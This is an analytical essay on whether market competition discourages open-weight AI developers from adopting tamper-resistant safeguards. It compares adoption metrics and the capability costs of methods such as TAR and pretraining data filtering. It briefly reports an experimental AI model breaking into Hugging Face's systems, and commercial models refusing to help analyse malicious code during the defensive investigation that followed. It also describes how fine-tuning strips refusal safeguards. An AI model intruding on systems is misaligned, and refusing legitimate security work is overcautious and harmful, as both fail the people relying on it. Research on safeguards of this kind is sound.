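# Competitive pressure against costly safeguards in the open-weight model market

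## Open-weight models, tamper resistance and the claim to be tested

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China release such models, as do Google, OpenAI and Meta in the United States, and they compete to have programmers and researchers build on them. Anyone who can modify a model can also try to remove its safeguards, which the developer built in to stop it from helping with serious harm. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive modification, but some of these make a model less capable or harder to adapt. The worry is that a developer who adopts such a safeguard while its rivals do not will lose users to them without preventing any harm.

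### What a release gives away

A model's parameters, usually called weights, are numbers that it learns during training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inkling, the first model from the American start-up Thinking Machines, has 975 billion of them, according to IBM. Most developers who publish weights keep their training data and code to themselves, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prefers "open-weight" to "open source". Licences also vary, though they constrain people less than one might expect. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's open-weight models ended up in Chinese military use, which their licence forbade.

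Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but someone who downloads a model can start from the finished product. Often they want to fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to adapt it to a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as examples. A published fine-tuned model is a derivative. The term also covers models made by merging existing ones or by attaching small add-on sets of weights (adapters), and some counts include compressed copies.

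Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the company's bet that businesses care less about having the smartest general-purpose model than about having one they can customize. If that is right, a safeguard that interferes with fine-tuning makes a developer's model less attractive to businesses even if its scores don't drop.

Open-weight models are also capable enough that misuse is a serious concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability.

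### Why a developer cannot take it back

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can replace it. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot withdraw. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delist a model, and that probably stops many casual misusers. But delisting does not affect copies that people have saved or uploaded elsewhere, and nobody can make those people install a corrected version.

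Policing has the same problem. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, scan requests and answers with separate filters, and cut off an account. No company has that control over someone running a downloaded copy, who can also ignore any filters that came with it. DeepSeek conceded this in a risk policy published on 3 December 2026. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, when the company plans to release a model openly, it will test it without service-side protections, since those do not come with the weights.

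### Refusals and tamper resistance

Only safeguards inside the weights remain, and the usual one is to train the model, late in development, to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* explains that this discourages the model from using what it knows but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Later training that changes the model's behavior can therefore make the knowledge available again. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which even well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to flag the change.

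Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard holds when someone modifies the model's weights. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing it burdensome. Researchers often measure this burden in steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one update to the weights.

Some methods put a nearly finished model through special training so that it resists later changes. Their inventors often report resistance to training on thousands of examples or more, but when other teams attack the same methods, the best last around several hundred steps. In pretraining data filtering, the developer instead removes text on dangerous subjects before the main training run, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained this way resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on text about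 biological threats, more than ten times better than the post-training methods used for comparison. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with a question. Casper and colleagues doubt that even thousands of steps are a meaningful barrier, given how little computing they require.

### The claim in four links

The claim that competition punishes tamper resistance is really a chain of four:

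1. Developers of open-weight models compete for adoption, and losing it hurts them.
2. Tamper resistance imposes a tax. Either the model performs worse in general than the same model without the safeguard (a capability tax), or fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose costs more or works less well (a fine-tunability tax).
3. Users respond to the tax by choosing a comparable model, meaning a rival release close enough in capability, size and licence to use instead.
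4. A developer who adopts the safeguard while makers of comparable models do not (unilateral adoption) therefore loses users, reduces no misuse, or both.

Parts of this argument are easy to find in print. Casper and colleagues say private incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models are limited. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, interviews the computer scientist Ion Stoica, who thinks that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports a similar argument from advocates of open weights, that bad people will get hold of open-weight AI regardless. These claims cover the first and last steps of the argument, but leave open whether the safeguards cost much and whether anyone switches models because of that cost.

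Competition for adoption would be the wrong starting point if developers released weights for reasons that do not depend on how many people use them, or if large swings in adoption made no difference to what they released next. Developers also have to mind losing the particular users whom a safeguard would drive away, and evidence that they like high download counts is not enough to show this.

Refuting the tax would require a safeguard that withstands outside attack, in a model that matches an otherwise identical one without it, both on general tests and in harmless fine-tuning. The claim is well supported for post-training methods but already looks doubtful for data filtering. Casper and colleagues find that post-training safeguards that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to do major damage to the model's general knowledge and fluency. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* showed no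 observed loss in capabilities unrelated to the filtered subject, though they were small, at 6.9 billion parameters against Inkling's 975 billion. But a laboratory that wants a virology assistant may well need the knowledge that was filtered out. Filtering may therefore avoid a general tax and still impose a steep one on a few legitimate users.

The third link fails if users keep their current model even though a comparable, untaxed one is available. They might not notice the tax, or they might have built too much on the model to switch. The link is hard to confirm because people often switch models for other reasons, such as price, size and novelty. Ideally, one would compare two models that differ only in the safeguard and see which one people choose.

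In the last link, "self-defeating" can mean two different things. Unilateral adoption is *commercially self-defeating* if the developer loses more from departing users than it gains. It is *self-defeating for safety* if misuse stays the same because misusers use a comparable model instead. The commercial claim would be false if the developer kept its users or won enough new ones, such as companies worried about liability, to make up for those who left. The safety claim would be false if misuse fell, either because some would-be misusers did not switch or because the model they switched to was worse at the harmful task.

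A safeguard can be self-defeating commercially without being self-defeating for safety, and vice versa. Commercial self-defeat requires developers who care about adoption, a safeguard with some drawback, and users who leave because of it. None of these is necessary for a safeguard to be self-defeating for safety. Even if a perfectly tamper-resistant safeguard had no drawbacks and no ordinary users left, a misuser could still download the rival model, and the safeguard would have prevented nothing. A safeguard could also drive away many ordinary users and still prevent some harm. Whether that was worth losing the users is a separate question.

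Both claims depend on a comparable model being available. If a developer's release is clearly ahead of every other open-weight model, neither ordinary users nor misusers can switch without giving something up. The claim should therefore be strongest for mid-ranked developers and weakest for a leader while its lead lasts.

### The shortage of direct evidence

The obvious test would be to watch what happens to a popular model whose developer trained it to resist tampering, but there seem to be few such models, if any. Casper and colleagues took ten organisations with very high download totals on Hugging Face and read the documentation for the most downloaded model, or model family, that each had released in 2025. They found no mention of tamper-resistance training. For six of the ten, the developers describe some curation of training data for safety, from a few sentences on Alibaba's Qwen3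 to a full section on IBM's Granite 3.3. Some of those passages concern later safety training rather than the main training run, where filtering seems to improve tamper resistance most. Casper and colleagues stress that a developer can use a technique without documenting it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is an apparent exception, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names it as a release that used some of the techniques researchers have proposed for tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues, however, found no mention of tamper-resistance training for it. The two sources differ mostly because the Report's list of techniques includes data filtering, which OpenAI did describe for gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* documents at length an evaluation in which the company's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity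 and compared the result with other models. Such an evaluation helps a developer judge how bad the effects of tampering could be, but it does not make tampering harder.

Documents from two developers suggest that 2026 has not changed this. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which explains the decision to release Inkling, calls refusal safeguards shallow and treats the removal of dangerous knowledge, by data curation or later training, as an open research question. The company released the weights because its tests, including a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities, indicated that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. DeepSeek's policy likewise sorts planned releases by how they compare with the strongest open-weight model and with frontier closed models. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), another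 Chinese news report, the company may remove dangerous capabilities from a model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. That could one day amount to a tamper-resistant safeguard, but for now it is a policy option and not a feature of a released model. These documents cover only two developers, so some other 2026 release could include such training.

Both companies use something close to the safety half of the fourth link in their release decisions. If a model adds little to what anyone can already download, a safeguard on it would presumably prevent little harm.

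Most of the market evidence must therefore come from other costly safeguards, especially refusals. Hall reports that after an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face wanted AI help with its investigation. The American commercial models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. A user did switch models because of a safeguard, but the safeguard was refusal, and the models it left were commercial ones, not open-weight models hardened against tampering. The user was also a single company investigating an attack on itself.

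Users' reactions to refusals may overstate how they would react to tamper resistance. Anyone can run into a refusal in the middle of a task, but a person who never fine-tunes might not notice tamper resistance unless it makes the model less capable. Reactions to refusals may also understate the effect, because people who dislike an open-weight model's refusals can switch to a derivative without them. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tamper resistance is meant to prevent such derivatives, which would leave a dissatisfied user having to switch to a rival model. It is hard to say which of these biases is larger, and more data on refusals would not settle it.

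The shortage of tamper-resistant releases is weak evidence that developers skip the safeguard because it would lose them users. Casper and colleagues allow that developers may not be using such safeguards widely, or may be using them without documenting it, but they also suggest that effective methods may not exist yet. If none exist, tamper-resistant releases would be just as scarce without competitive pressure.

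## What open-weight developers compete for

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the simplest way of charging for the model, so it has to gain money or influence in some other way. How much losing users harms the company depends on where that money or influence comes from.

### Why companies give weights away

Businesses can run Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, on their own machines for free, but many prefer to rent computing, and Alibaba wants them to rent it from Alibaba Cloud. In a results statement from early 2026, Alibaba Cloud called Qwen central to Alibaba's AI offering and reported that cloud revenue had risen 36% to 43.3 billion yuan. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes the company distributing Qwen through its cloud to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. It is unclear how much of the cloud unit's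 growth comes from open models, since it also sells many unrelated services. The link between open models and revenue may become more direct, since Alibaba has said it intends to charge the heaviest users of its open models, according to the Russian news item *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

NVIDIA sells chips, so it earns money even when someone runs Qwen on them, and it has less to lose than most developers if another company's model wins. It still has a reason to care who wins, because Chinese developers increasingly release models with explicit support for Chinese chips, as Hugging Face (2026) noted in its spring review of the models on its site. Darth Sahara reports that NVIDIA has openly said it intends to compete with China in open models.

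Meta's reasons for releasing open models were less direct. On an earnings call in February 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that outside programmers make open models cheaper to run, that software is easier to build into Meta's products once it becomes an industry standard, and that open work helps Meta recruit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, similarly said in a 2024 interview that open release earns a company respect and makes it attractive to engineers. A company with these motives needs programmers and researchers to like its models, even if they don't pay for them.

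OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer, sell access to models that they host themselves. OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss in August 2025 pointed people who wanted image input or built-in tools to its paid service. Mistral gives some models away and requires businesses to buy a licence for others. The free models serve partly as samples. But if the licence allows it, anyone can host a free model and charge less than its developer does. Even so, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that DeepSeek's list price for generated text rose by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026.

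Governments are also involved. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) links Chinese companies' shift to open release with a national strategy of getting AI into industry early. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and over 100 models there in 2025. South Korea picked five companies in 2025 to build competitive domestic models. But governments can also discourage open release. Darth Sahara mentions that Beijing might restrict foreign access to the strongest Chinese models, which would reduce the international reach that Qwen depends on.

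These motives depend on different users. Cloud and hosting sales need customers with budgets, while a standard needs many programmers, including ones who never spend anything. Recruitment probably depends more on researchers' opinion than on the total number of users. Researchers use these models heavily, and at the latest editions of three leading machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones three to one, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn figures. No single measure of adoption covers all these groups, and each common measure has serious flaws.

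### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed public count of language models. It tracks about 1,500 of the main models released since ChatGPT and is part of a project that campaigns for stronger American open models. By March 2026, Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 476 million, including automated downloads. In September 2025, each had about 325 million.

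Lambert and Brand count any request to the servers that hold a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Software companies run automatic tests that fetch a small model each time a programmer changes something, and every fetch counts. A large company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers counts as one download. AI World adds that some people download a model repeatedly just to raise its count.

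Small models benefit most from this. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models from Alibaba together had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. Much of this demand is real, because small models are useful and cheap to run. But someone who can run a model on a laptop has little reason to rent Alibaba's computers, so losing some of those downloads might cost the company very little.

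Lambert and Brand try to correct for size with what they call the Relative Adoption Metric. For a model *m* in size class *b*, *t* days after release, it is

RAM(*m*, *t*) = D(*m*, *t*) / C₁₀(*b*, *t*),

where D is the model's total downloads so far and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest total in a reference group of popular models of that size at the same age. A model between 1 and 5 billion parameters needs about 500,000 downloads in its first 30 days to score 1. GLM-5, a very large Chinese model, scored 20 after 30 days and was still above 7 after 90. MiniMax M2.1, also Chinese, started above 4 and had dropped to 0.78 by day 90. The metric makes a large model's popularity visible, though it inherits every flaw of the downloads it divides.

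Better download data can change which developer ranks first. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses internal Hugging Face records that count at most one download per user, per model, per day. It also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching some old models that hardly anyone uses. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek's took 9.6% of downloads and Qwen's 4.6%. In *The ATOM Report*, by contrast, DeepSeek's all-time total in January 2026 was less than half of Qwen's total from the previous September. The two studies cover different models and periods, but repeated automatic fetching of small Qwen models probably explains much of the difference. The biggest share in the deduplicated count, 16.4%, went to an account that repackages other developers' models for use on personal computers.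 Whether to credit those downloads to the repackager or the original developer is a matter of choice, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* does it both ways.

Hugging Face published its own mid-year figures in August 2026. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), Qwen had 2.045 billion downloads on the site in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. The Qwen figure is more than double the ATOM total and covers a much shorter period. Lambert and Brand exclude some categories, such as models that only turn text into numbers for search engines, and their data stop in March.

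Alibaba itself claimed over 3 billion downloads. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* explains that this is a cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope, a Chinese site that Alibaba runs. Rai gives it as a six-month total, which looks like a mistake. The total is still odd, because Hugging Face alone could account for nearly all of it. Alibaba had already announced a billion downloads there by 21 January 2026, and adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion gives roughly 3 billion, minus three weeks of overlap. Either the other platforms add little or the two companies count differently.

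### Derivatives

The number of derivatives should be a better measure for a safeguard that interferes with fine-tuning, because it comes closer to counting the people the safeguard would inconvenience. People who upload a modified model to Hugging Face can label it with the name of the original model. Lambert and Brand use these labels to count derivatives, but exclude those with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.

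The biggest gap in this measure is private work, because companies that fine-tune a model for their own products rarely upload the result. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* cites Cursor, an American company whose coding model, Composer, is a fine-tuned version of a large Chinese one. A customer like that may be worth more to a developer than thousands of hobbyists, yet it may never appear in the count. Spam also distorts the count. Lambert and Brand attribute a strange jump in Qwen's share in June 2024 to spam that got through their filter.

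Hugging Face's count is broader. The August report, which Constellation Research quotes at length, gives 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's number, and 82,506 of Google's models. 凤凰网 reports that Qwen's count had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Compressed and converted copies seem to make up a sizeable part of Qwen's count. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand digest, gives 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to a single format for personal computers, of which Qwen's own team published 54. If the August total includes all of these conversions, they make up nearly a fifth of it. Compressing a model does not require fine-tuning it, so a safeguard that only made fine-tuning harder would not necessarily deter the people who make these copies.

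Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives at the same time, about twice Hugging Face's count. Hugging Face counts only derivatives on its own site, which could explain some of the gap of almost 149,000. But derivatives on ModelScope are unlikely to be the main reason unless that site has grown enormously, because the Shanghai government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) reported just over 70,000 models on the whole site in mid-2025.

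The definition of a derivative probably matters more. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted about 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name. If that ratio still held in August, the looser count would have been close to 270,000, and models on ModelScope could easily account for the rest. Alibaba's earlier claims fit this reading. Alibaba claimed over 170,000 derivatives in a text that the World Internet Conference (2025) published in November 2025, and over 180,000 two months later, according to the Hangzhou government's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026). Both figures are far above Hugging Face's stricter March count and not far below its looser one.

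Some of the 300,000 derivatives may not come from Qwen. On one slide, Alibaba Cloud attributes more than 200,000 derivatives to "TONGYI Models", and Alibaba's Tongyi laboratory also makes the Wan image and video models. This explanation is inferred, since Alibaba's announcements give a total without a method. Qwen leads by a wide margin on either count, so the doubled figure matters mainly for estimating how many people fine-tune Qwen.

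### Tokens, likes and leaderboards

Downloads and derivatives don't show how much a model is used, so analysts often turn to OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models hosted by many companies and publishes how many tokens (short pieces of text) each model handles. Its ranking is very different from those based on downloads or derivatives. DeepSeek's models accounted for up to 75.6% of open-model tokens in June 2025 and still had 31.1% in January 2026, when Llama's share had fallen to zero.

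OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected its data because the choice of models and the user base are limited and the numbers overrepresent models that are hard to get elsewhere. The data that Lambert and Brand received also cover only the ten most used open models each month, so a developer whose users are spread over many models can look smaller than it is or be missing entirely. This is a particular problem for Qwen, which has hundreds of models.

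Someone who looked only at OpenRouter would probably overestimate how far open models have displaced closed ones. Mozilla reports that eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models in August 2026 were open-weight. On Vercel, a platform for building and hosting web applications, open models handled only about a third of AI requests in June, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The two figures measure slightly different things, so they give only a rough idea of how large the bias is.

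Likes are easier to interpret, if only because nobody mistakes them for a measure of usage. Hugging Face users like a model to bookmark or endorse it. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, collected over 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the site. Inkling-2-Mini from Thinking Machines got 6,921 in 13 days, the fastest start for any Western model. Likes follow novelty, and The AI Wire reports that only one model is among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded. But a young company trying to hire or raise money may want exactly those two weeks of attention from a release.

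Leaderboards rank models by quality, which developers hope will lead to adoption. On Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and the site turns these votes into a score like a chess rating. The scores depend on the site's method. In May 2025, Arena began adjusting scores for style by default, so that a model gains less from answers that merely look good, and Lambert and Brand had to add 59.2 points to all earlier scores to keep their series continuous. Other rankings, such as the Artificial Analysis index, average the results of standard tests.

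A capability tax would hurt a developer mainly by lowering its leaderboard rank. Lambert and Brand think that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, since people choose the best open model by default. If so, a developer near the top could lose many users by dropping even a point or two. Their own data give some reason to doubt this. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all make models that rank near the top, but Interconnects compares their adoption at the start of 2026 to a rounding error. Rank seems to help a lot when a developer also offers convenient sizes and a permissive licence, and much less when its only product is a model too big for most people to run.

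### The feedback loop and where it breaks

Developers want derivatives of their models partly because these attract more users, who then make derivatives of their own. If many programmers fine-tune Qwen, some will publish their results, along with the settings that worked and the mistakes to avoid. Tutorial writers pick the model that most readers will have, and toolmakers ensure their software runs it well. The next programmer, with a week to build something, finds a ready recipe for Qwen and perhaps nothing comparable for a rival, so chooses Qwen and later publishes another derivative. Rai describes this cycle as self-reinforcing. theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, adds that a family with models of every size keeps people from leaving, because someone who starts with a small model on a laptop can move to a large hosted one in the same family.

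If a safeguard made a model harder to fine-tune, the model's developer would lose the users put off by the difficulty. Fewer recipes and tools for the model would then circulate, so the developer would also lose some users who had never noticed the difficulty.

Hugging Face points out that Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, not just after launches. One would expect this steady growth if developers chose Qwen by default, but also if it was simply the best family available at most sizes for the whole period. Interconnects gives quality as the main reason for the success of Chinese models. It is unclear how much being the default helps, because the two explanations can be distinguished only when the leader is no longer the best.

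Mistral and Meta each led the open-weight market and then lost share. Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57% in December 2023, and by February 2026 all European developers together had 4%. Meta's decline was slower. Llama still attracted about a tenth of new derivatives after a year with few releases, and a Llama model from July 2024 remained the most downloaded in its size class in May 2026. Existing tools and habits seem to have slowed Meta's decline without preventing it. Hugging Face observes that developers who stop improving tend to lose share quickly.

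DeepSeek shows that a developer can also succeed without the loop. It dominated OpenRouter for months and has 47% of downloads among models above 250 billion parameters. Yet Qwen, Meta and Google together took about nine tenths of new derivatives in February 2026, leaving a tenth for DeepSeek and everyone else. This is probably because fine-tuning a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes expensive hardware, so most people use a hosted copy unmodified. DeepSeek itself fine-tuned Qwen to build several smaller models that reason like its flagship R1. The version with 32 billion parameters and R1 have each had nearly 25 million downloads.

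A model's usage can rise or fall quickly when it has few derivatives. Xiaomi released a large model in December 2025 and had 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens by January. A developer in DeepSeek's position would risk little by adding a safeguard that only made fine-tuning harder, and much more by adding one that made the model worse. Harder fine-tuning looks like the bigger threat to Alibaba, whose models have an enormous number of derivatives.

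### Developers who need little market share

Some developers do not need a large market share to keep going. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes its OLMo models, along with their training data and code, mainly so that researchers can study how a language model works. Ai2 has continued this work with a small share of the market. OLMo had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, while Qwen had ten times as many in February alone.

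Universities and publicly funded laboratories are in a similar position. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published everything. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data, also came from outside the market, as a joint project of the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

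Public funding does not necessarily make developers indifferent to competition, however. South Korea chose its national champions to be competitive, and a government that funds a domestic model to reduce its citizens' reliance on foreign ones will presumably want them to use it. Even Ai2 has to persuade researchers that OLMo is good enough to be worth studying. These developers could adopt moderately costly safeguards more easily than Alibaba or Mistral, but few people would be using the safeguarded models.

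## What tamper resistance costs in capability

Tamper resistance may require a developer to spend more on computing before release, or it may make the model worse, either at everything or only at the restricted subject. Rivals do not gain equally from these effects. A general loss of capability affects everyone who uses the model, but users never see the extra spending on computing, and most people who download a model would probably never notice that it was bad at virology.

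Researchers have measured how much capability models lose from three kinds of safeguard: training a finished model against simulated attacks, filtering the pretraining data, and confining dangerous knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can delete. So far, they have found a large general loss only from training against attacks.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the best-documented method of this kind. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, so that its internal activations moved towards random noise whenever it read text on a dangerous subject, such as biological threats. Its accuracy on the subject fell close to chance, but fine-tuning attacks restored most of what was lost.

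The second stage makes that recovery harder. In each of 750 rounds, the training program attacks the model as a misuser would, usually by fine-tuning it on dangerous text for 64 steps. It then tests the attacked model on dangerous text that the attack did not use and works out which change to the weights would have made the attack less successful. Finally, it applies that change to the model as it was before the attack. Over many rounds, training looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

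*a* · T(attack(θ)) + *b* · R(θ)

T is the tamper-resistance loss, averaged over the simulated attacks. For dangerous knowledge, it is low when the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text are close to random guessing over its whole vocabulary. R is the retain loss, measured on harmless text without any attack. It is low when the model still predicts that text well and its internal activations have changed little. The fixed numbers *a* and *b* set how much each loss counts. For biological threats, Tamirisa and colleagues set *a* to 4 and *b* to 1.

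The choice of T matters a great deal. Earlier researchers trained for a high prediction error after the attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model's error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell quickly, so an attacker only had to keep going. Training for random guessing instead kept the error high throughout the simulated attack.

They measured the general loss with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and left out the subjects related to the restricted one. The table compares the results in their 2024 preprint with those in the final version, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025.

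| Restricted subject | MMLU without safeguard | With TAR, 2024 preprint | With TAR, 2025 final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | 67.3% | 54.9% | 54.7% |
| Chemical threats | 68.2% | 57.9% | 56.5% |
| Cyberattacks | 68.2% | 55.8% | 60.7% |

The average loss was 11.7 percentage points in the preprint and 10.6 in the final version. The results changed because Tamirisa and colleagues retrained the models after cleaning the supposedly harmless training text, which had contained a lot of material on the restricted subjects.

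In the preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but in the final version they claim only hundreds. Other researchers had found that the results at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's data. This happened because a software fault had made the test attacks reuse data orders from the model's training. A developer who adopted TAR would therefore lose about as much capability as the preprint suggested, but get less protection.

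Tamirisa and colleagues also trained a separate TAR model whose refusals were meant to survive tampering. It scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a test in which another AI model grades conversations out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the original model. Both versions of the paper give these figures. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original model. This is a poor trade-off, since the TAR model lost over a fifth of its MT-Bench score and still answered most harmful requests after the attacks.

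### Why the two losses conflict

A model uses many of the same weights to process a paper on vaccines and a paper on bioweapons, so a change that makes it hard to relearn one subject will often make it worse at the other. The formula does not itself require a general loss of capability. If a model stored dangerous biology in its own set of weights, training could ruin those weights and leave the others alone. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting a model's weights with noise would give strong tamper resistance but make the model useless.

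In the biological version, increasing *a*, the weight on tamper resistance, made the model more resistant but less capable in general. With *a* at 1, the model scored 62.5% on general subjects. After attacks, it answered 39.9% of the questions on dangerous biology correctly, where guessing would get 25%. Raising *a* to 4 lowered accuracy on dangerous biology after attacks by 4.7 points, to 35.2%, but it also lowered general accuracy by 7.8 points, to 54.7%.

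Much of the loss in general accuracy seems to come from removing the dangerous knowledge. The scrambling stage alone lowered general accuracy from 67.3% to 59.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues skipped scrambling and only trained against attacks, general accuracy was 62.5% and the model resisted attacks almost as well as full TAR. But it also answered 47.3% of the dangerous questions correctly before any attack, so someone could have misused it without modifying it.

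With *a* at 1, however, the model that went through both stages did better on general subjects than the model that went through scrambling alone, presumably because the second stage kept training it on harmless text. A developer can therefore keep more capability by accepting somewhat weaker resistance.

TAR needs only modest computing for a model of this size. Tamirisa and colleagues ran it on eight NVIDIA A100 chips, although its 750 rounds of 64 simulated attack steps add up to 48,000 steps. They list the computing needed for larger models as an unsolved problem. The *Deep Ignorance* team left TAR out of its comparisons, partly because it considered the method computationally demanding and delicate.

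### The same model on a harder exam

MMLU may understate how much TAR damages a model's capabilities. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to test a TAR model published by the method's inventors. The model scored about 0.18, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct without the safeguard scored about 0.45.

Part of the gap comes from formatting. In 22% of its responses, the TAR model wrote out one of the options instead of giving its letter, and the automatic marking counted these as wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model mark the answers by their content, the score rose to 24%. By that measure, formatting accounts for about 6 points of the drop, though they put the figure at 8 elsewhere in the paper. Either way, about 20 of the 27 points are due to wrong answers.

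Even with the more generous marking, the TAR model lost nearly half of its MMLU-Pro score. The biological version had lost less than a fifth of its score on ordinary MMLU. Some of this difference comes from guessing, because random answers score about 25% on a four-option exam. If we count only the points above that level, the loss on MMLU is 30%, still much smaller than the loss on MMLU-Pro. TAR may harm a model's ability to work through difficult questions more than its recall of facts. A person who used both models for an afternoon would probably notice the difference.

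Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, appear to reduce capability even more, but neither result is good evidence of the effect of tamper resistance itself. Llama models that scored around 0.4 on MMLU-Pro scored between 0.07 and 0.09 with these defences. Some of the CTRL model's responses just repeated the word "assistant". But when Hossain and colleagues trained a model on the same mix of data without CTRL's special curation, it did just as badly, so the data or the training settings are more likely to be the cause. The T-Vaccine paper measured performance only after users fine-tuned the model for a task, and the method may not have been meant to work well before that.

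Poor settings can increase the loss of capability in other methods too. Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for two defences, one of them a variant of TAR, on three models each. The loss shrank in five of the six cases. For a defence called Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the loss on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.14 to 0.08.

Some defences barely reduce capability. CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests far apart, left the MMLU-Pro score at about 0.45. But for each of the 21 models in the main comparison, with or without an added defence, Hossain and colleagues found at least one attack that made the model much more likely to help with harmful requests while lowering its MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

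This makes the capability loss from post-training methods hard to interpret. The measurements come from methods that do not reliably work, and a method that did work could reduce capability more or less than TAR does. For now, a developer choosing among them can have a weak safeguard with almost no capability loss or a somewhat stronger one with a loss that users would notice.

### Filtering the training data

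Pretraining data filtering avoids the conflict between TAR's two losses. If the model never learns the dangerous material, the developer does not have to damage anything to remove it.

*Deep Ignorance* compares several models that have the same design and 6.9 billion parameters but differ in their training data. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion in a main phase and 50 billion in a final phase that had more scientific and instructional text. One model trained on unfiltered data, and the others trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. This comparison comes close to the ideal way of measuring a capability tax.

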